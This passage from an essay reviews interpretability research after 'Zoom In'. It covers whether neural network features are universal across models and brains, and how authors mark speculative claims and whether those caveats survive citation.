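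The second possibility is worse for "Zoom In", but it mainly threatens the first claim. If activations can be split into features in several equally good ways, no single set is the "fundamental unit", and it makes little sense to ask whether individual features recur.

### Subspaces and rotations

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and found that a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared in almost every run or in almost none.

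Deleting the unstable features barely affected the autoencoder's accuracy or GPT-2's predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more harm. To make the comparison fair, the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because stable features are active more than twice as often. Unstable features more often respond to superficial properties of text. Automatic descriptions of them mention a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

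The unstable features are more than noise. Together they occupy a subspace, a set of directions that includes every combination of its members, and this subspace is similar from seed to seed. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. However, the subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the maximum, so two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal. The researchers found better evidence by training a classifier to recognize unstable features by their directions in one run. It worked almost equally well in other runs.

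All 96 autoencoders describe a single GPT-2, so this result shows how to improve the tool, but not whether two language models share features. On that question, McCann's May 2026 paper proposes that separately trained transformers have the same features up to a rotation, as in the example with three directions in a plane. On this view, universality holds for features considered together with all their rotations, but not for literal directions.

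McCann tested the idea on the bracket-checking models and on nine copies of Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed badly on most layers of another, often doing worse than guessing the average activation every time. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two copies. After this rotation, the autoencoder accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance in the second copy's activations.

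Good reconstruction after a rotation may show little more than that the two sets of activations have the same overall shape. In the bracket-checking models, the same kind of autoencoder also accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations. A stricter test is whether a feature fires on the same text in both copies. On this test, rotation raised the average correlation in Pythia-70m from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. So rotation explains part of the mismatch, but many features still behave differently.

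A second result is hard to reconcile with the proposal. McCann reports that the rotations between copies are indistinguishable from random ones. Yet he also reports that over 98% of feature directions match before any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9 in Pythia-70m. After a random rotation in a space of 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand candidates should have a cosine of only about 0.15. Perhaps the autoencoders for different copies started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, which would make the match another artifact of the autoencoders.

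McCann notes that models with more than 10 billion parameters remain to be tested, and the other comparisons of autoencoder features described here also used small models. The most capable current models could be more alike or less alike than the ones studied.

### Whole representations

A looser comparison measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to one another, without matching individual features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as models improve they converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their measure of agreement between vision and language models rose with the models' ability, but only to about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if models do converge in this way, they might not share circuits.

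Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested a related claim from earlier research, that image networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their input end up nearly interchangeable. They confirmed that on ImageNet, more robust networks have more similar internal representations, but on two other image collections this trend mostly disappeared for ordinary images. The networks' predictions did not converge either, and on ordinary images their average agreement fell as robustness rose. The disagreement arose in the final layer, and retraining that layer reduced it, so two networks can represent images in similar ways and still make different predictions.

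### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

"Zoom In" named high-low frequency detectors as a feature to look for in brains. Six years later, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a close parallel in the first area of the mouse's cortex to process vision.

The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to any image. For each neuron, they used this model to design the image that should excite it most. They then designed 20 more images that differed as much as possible from each other but should still produce at least 85% of the maximum response. They showed all these images to the same mice the next day. The neurons responded to the 20 images at about 75% of the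 level of their response to the best image, not far below the prediction.

The 20 images showed what each neuron ignores. For many neurons, one part of the field of view had to contain a fixed pattern, but the other could contain any crop of a particular texture. Images built this way produced 86% of the response to the original 20, while images made entirely of texture produced 31%. The texture was finer than the fixed pattern in 77% of neurons and coarser in about 5%. In simulations with artificial gratings, 39% of neurons preferred a boundary where only the fineness of the pattern changed, 22% preferred one where only its orientation changed, and 38% preferred one where both changed.

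The mouse neurons loosely resemble the artificial detectors. Both kinds of neuron prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and both probably help to find the edges of objects. But this contrast defines the artificial detectors, while in the mouse neurons it is only a strong tendency. The researchers identified those neurons by their tolerance for shifted texture. The mouse neurons are also more selective. Replacing the fixed pattern with pieces of random photographs cut their response to 55%, while the artificial detectors draw on general signals for fine and coarse texture. Ding and colleagues compare the two kinds of neuron in their discussion section but did not run the same tests on both.

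The artificial feature did not guide the search either. The team describes its approach as data-driven, and in an earlier conference abstract, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2022) presented the work as the discovery of a "spatially-localized phase invariance", in the traditional vocabulary of vision research. People who are not looking for a feature are less likely to imagine it. But nobody had specified in advance how similar a brain cell would have to be to count as a match, and a comparison made afterward can pick out the similarities.

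Ding and colleagues also toned down their conclusion. The abstract of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The abstract of the published version does not mention artificial networks' features, and the discussion says only that the two-part structure "may be a common feature" of both. The weaker wording suits the evidence better. "Zoom In" publicly named the right kind of feature years in advance, which counts in favor of universality, but one approximate match in early vision falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" it described.

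## Did other interpretability authors adopt the practice, and do labels survive citation?

Some later authors mark conjecture at least as clearly as "Zoom In" did. Some label a whole publication, while others label a single hypothesis, the strength of an argument, or the review status of a source.

### What later authors label

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short notes from the AI company's interpretability team, opens with a label that applies to all of them. The team asks readers to treat the results as if a colleague were describing them "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", not as a mature paper. *Circuits Updates* (2025), published twenty months later, repeats the request word for word.

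A label on a whole publication is hard to miss, but it doesn't tell readers which results are less certain than others, so the team sometimes adds more specific caveats. In 2024 it listed features from an eight-layer language model, called its confidence in the descriptions "moderate" and compared them to a biologist's field notes. It also warned that the list was far from a random sample, because the researchers had looked for features relevant to safety. Another note in the same collection recommended a new way to revive inactive units in sparse autoencoders. The team has since added a line above that note saying that its views have changed and pointing readers to a later update.

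The 2025 collection includes a small example of a labeled hunch. Two researchers had noticed that an English text and its French translation activate more of the same features when the text is longer. This could be because stray activations inflate the overlap, or because the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads. The researchers wrote that they had expected the second explanation to be right, then tested it by comparing the first and last sentences of matching paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features, as the second explanation predicts.

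*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, labels individual claims by printing definitions and hypotheses in separate numbered boxes. Hypotheses 3 and 4 are weak and strong universality, and Bereska and Gavves write below them that tests so far favor only the weak form. The boxes show which claims are conjecture, but readers have to learn from the surrounding text how well supported each one is.

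Olsson and colleagues went further in their 2022 paper on induction heads by grading their evidence. Their hypothesis was that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict later words in a text better than earlier ones. They gave six arguments, drawing on 34 models, and rated them separately for different kinds of model and for two versions of the claim. Their overall ratings were:

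| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with layers of neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the work | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of the work | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "strong" ratings come from experiments in which the researchers removed induction heads from small models and in-context learning fell sharply. They had not run these experiments on their largest models, so they left the column for those models blank in the argument's table. Another argument was that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same moment in training, but the researchers warned that they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model and that a third development might cause both.

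This grading is a clear improvement on the single label that "Zoom In" put on all three of its claims. Olsson and colleagues said in their abstract that the evidence differs between small and large models. They also wrote that they would "like to establish a norm" of reporting indirect evidence even when it is not fully conclusive. The grades are still the researchers' own judgment, though, and no stated rule separates "medium" from "strong". Their overall verdict also varies, from "only the beginnings of evidence" in the introduction to a "relatively strong, though not conclusive, case" a few pages later.

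Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) color-code the citations in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Formally published work is orange, and preprints, blog posts and other work without formal peer review are green. They warn that green does not automatically mean lower quality. The colors are useful in a field that publishes so much outside journals, but they describe only the source, so a paper's conjectures and its solid experiments get the same color.

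Some of these examples come from people who co-wrote "Zoom In" and kept up the practice. Olah co-wrote the induction heads paper, and he and Carter both contributed to the 2024 collection. The two surveys are better evidence that researchers elsewhere mark conjecture. But numbered hypotheses are common in many sciences, so Bereska and Gavves may not have got the idea from "Zoom In".

### Two audits of causal language

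A few good examples are weak evidence about the rest of the field. Two audits from 2026 cover more papers, but both examine causal language and neither counts labels.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each with what its method can show. They scored both on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

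1. Association: A and B occur together.
2. Intervention: changing A changes B.
3. Counterfactual: in this particular case, B would have been different if A had been.

Suppose researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and it can classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. This is evidence of association (rung 1), which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. If the paper reports that the model "encodes" plurality, the audit puts the wording on rung 3, two rungs above the evidence, because "encodes" can suggest that the model's computation depends on the information.

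The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of claims (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, and 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain it. A stricter count that excused conventional verbs and phrases such as "the circuit" gave a rate of 47%.

These figures are less certain than the interval suggests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding, with some human checking. When seven models recoded the same claims, their agreement on the wording was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), below Joshi and colleagues' target of 0.6. The share of claims coded as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and was only 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it worked from a fixed prompt. The paper is also inconsistent about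 its main example. Its coding rules put "encodes" on rung 3, but the checklist for authors at the end lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which would mean the probe result was worded correctly.

The audit measures roughly what someone would take away from a paper after skipping every label. It scored "may encode" the same as "encodes" because a hurried reader could miss the "may". The coder noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 overstated claims, which suggests that ignoring hedges did not inflate the result much, but the coder was not searching for hedges systematically. The scoring also ignores anything said elsewhere in the paper, so an author who writes "the circuit" in the abstract and admits in the discussion that other circuits may exist gets the same score as one who admits nothing. Under these rules, "Zoom In" would get no credit for the words "deliberately speculative".

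Joshi and colleagues say that their result "should not be cited as evidence" that the field's findings are untrustworthy. A strongly worded paper can also have strong evidence. One paper they used to calibrate the coding claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That claim scored as an overstatement, although several groups have replicated the paper's findings.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether authors state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. In activation patching, a common experiment, researchers replace some of a model's activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. If it does, they may conclude that they have found the mechanism. This assumes, among other things, that the replacement did not trigger a normally inactive route through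 the network.

None of the 10 papers in Lin and Liu's first sample had a section stating such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't discuss them at all. Lin and Liu judged that five of the papers treated a good score on some measure, such as how much of a behavior a circuit reproduces, as if it settled the causal question. They had picked the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them.

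Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. Their result adds very little, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract seldom shows which sections a paper has. They also agreed poorly on how much each paper had disclosed, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither audit compares papers from before and after 2020, or papers by authors who had and had not read "Zoom In", so even an accurate rate of overstatement can't show whether the essay made a difference.

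### Rules stricter than a label

Other researchers have asked for more than careful wording. Barez and colleagues cite several calls from 2025 and 2026, one of them by workshop organizers, for higher scientific standards such as falsifiable and reproducible claims. Lin and Liu turn the idea into a rule. Authors who use causal language should:

1. State in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association.
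2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List their assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

With a plain label, readers know not to rely on a claim yet. Under this rule, they also learn where the claim is likely to fail, which is more useful to anyone who wants to test it. "Zoom In" partly followed the rule for universality by explaining how research would have to change if the claim were false. It also challenged one assumption directly, with the example of the fur and dog detectors.

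The rule has drawbacks. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to check for substance, but that doesn't help with papers that authors publish themselves. The rule also applies only to causal claims, which excludes universality, a claim about similarity. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues would suit universality better, because authors would also list the alternatives they have not ruled out and state where the claim stops applying.

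A numerical threshold fixed before the analysis is stricter still, because readers can see when the author misses it. McCann set four for his study of bracket-checking models. He reasoned that a claim that misses a threshold has failed in a specific way, and its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. One threshold limited how far a network's predictions could differ from those of the algorithm it was supposed to follow. The difference was 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reported the miss.

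McCann acknowledges that the other three thresholds tested almost nothing when he applied them to the network he had used to build his explanation. Two became trivial when he changed how he predicted the effect of changing a component. He had planned to use a method called attribution patching, but in three of five networks its predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects. He then switched to a method whose predictions are mathematically identical to the measured effects, apart from a small approximation error. McCann explains the change and warns readers not to count these passes as evidence. Still, a threshold constrains an author only if the measurement is fixed along with the number. The tests became meaningful when he used them to compare separately trained networks, which failed them.

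Thresholds are also hard to set for an early conjecture, when nobody knows what number would be reasonable. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty with their cutoff for universal neurons. Researchers can label a claim without knowing such a number, so labels were the more practical choice in 2020. Later researchers who had something to measure could add a threshold.

### How a conjecture loses its label

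Readers often meet a claim first in someone else's summary. Chughtai and colleagues, who tested universality in small networks, call it "an open question" in their introduction. In the next section they write that Olah and colleagues "demonstrated the universality hypothesis in image models" and showed that the circuits behind the features are analogous. "Zoom In" had called its evidence anecdotal and had shown no matching circuits. The 2021 article on high-low frequency detectors did show some matching circuits, so Chughtai and colleagues may have merged the two. "Demonstrated" could also mean "gave examples of". But anyone who reads only that sentence will think the matter is settled for image models.

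The slip did little harm there, because the whole paper is a test of the claim. It is riskier in a review, since people read reviews to learn what a field has established. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, an overview of current methods, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) called universality "a fundamental premise" of the field. If it were false, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure", because each network could have its own procedures for the same task. "Zoom In" had said that the failure of this claim "wouldn't be completely fatal", which is more reasonable, since researchers could still study important models one at a time. Sawant and Krejčí keep the name "Universality Hypothesis", but they treat it as something the work has to assume, and their section on it mentions no evidence against it.

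The careful grades in the induction heads paper were also mostly lost in citation. Sawant and Krejčí write that induction heads "are key to the ability to learn in context", without separating small models from large ones. Bereska and Gavves refer to "induction circuits enabling in-context learning", also without a qualification. Olsson and colleagues had put the grades in their abstract, so a prominent position is evidently not enough to preserve them.

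A label can also disappear when a claim becomes a definition. "Zoom In" proposed, as speculation, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. In the review by Bereska and Gavves, Definition 1 says that features are the fundamental units of a network's representations. They label universality more clearly than "Zoom In" did, but they state the claim about features as a definition, which no experiment could contradict. A network might have no single set of fundamental units, as the differing results of sparse autoencoders suggest, and the definition would then describe nothing.

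Direct quotation preserves a label better than paraphrase. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) reprinted the passage from "Zoom In" about what would happen if universality were false, including the in-between cases. He called his own note "extremely speculative" and asked people to read it like a typical blog post. But he was quoting his own essay, so he had good reason to remember its caveats.

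Medical researchers have studied the same problem on a larger scale. Greenberg argued in the BMJ in 2009 that citations can give a claim authority it has not earned, because authors neglect papers that contradict it and papers with no data of their own repeat it. He also described "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone". *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence for removing tumors that have spread to the lungs, reports the same pattern among 51 studies of the operation. The studies cited one another heavily, while an article questioning whether the operation works received two citations.

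Misreading is fairly common too. According to *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% the cited article did not support the statement, and in another 11.1% it was open to a different interpretation. The examples from interpretability are hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate a similar rate for "Zoom In". That would require checking a random sample of the papers that cite the essay and recording how many mention that its claims were speculative.
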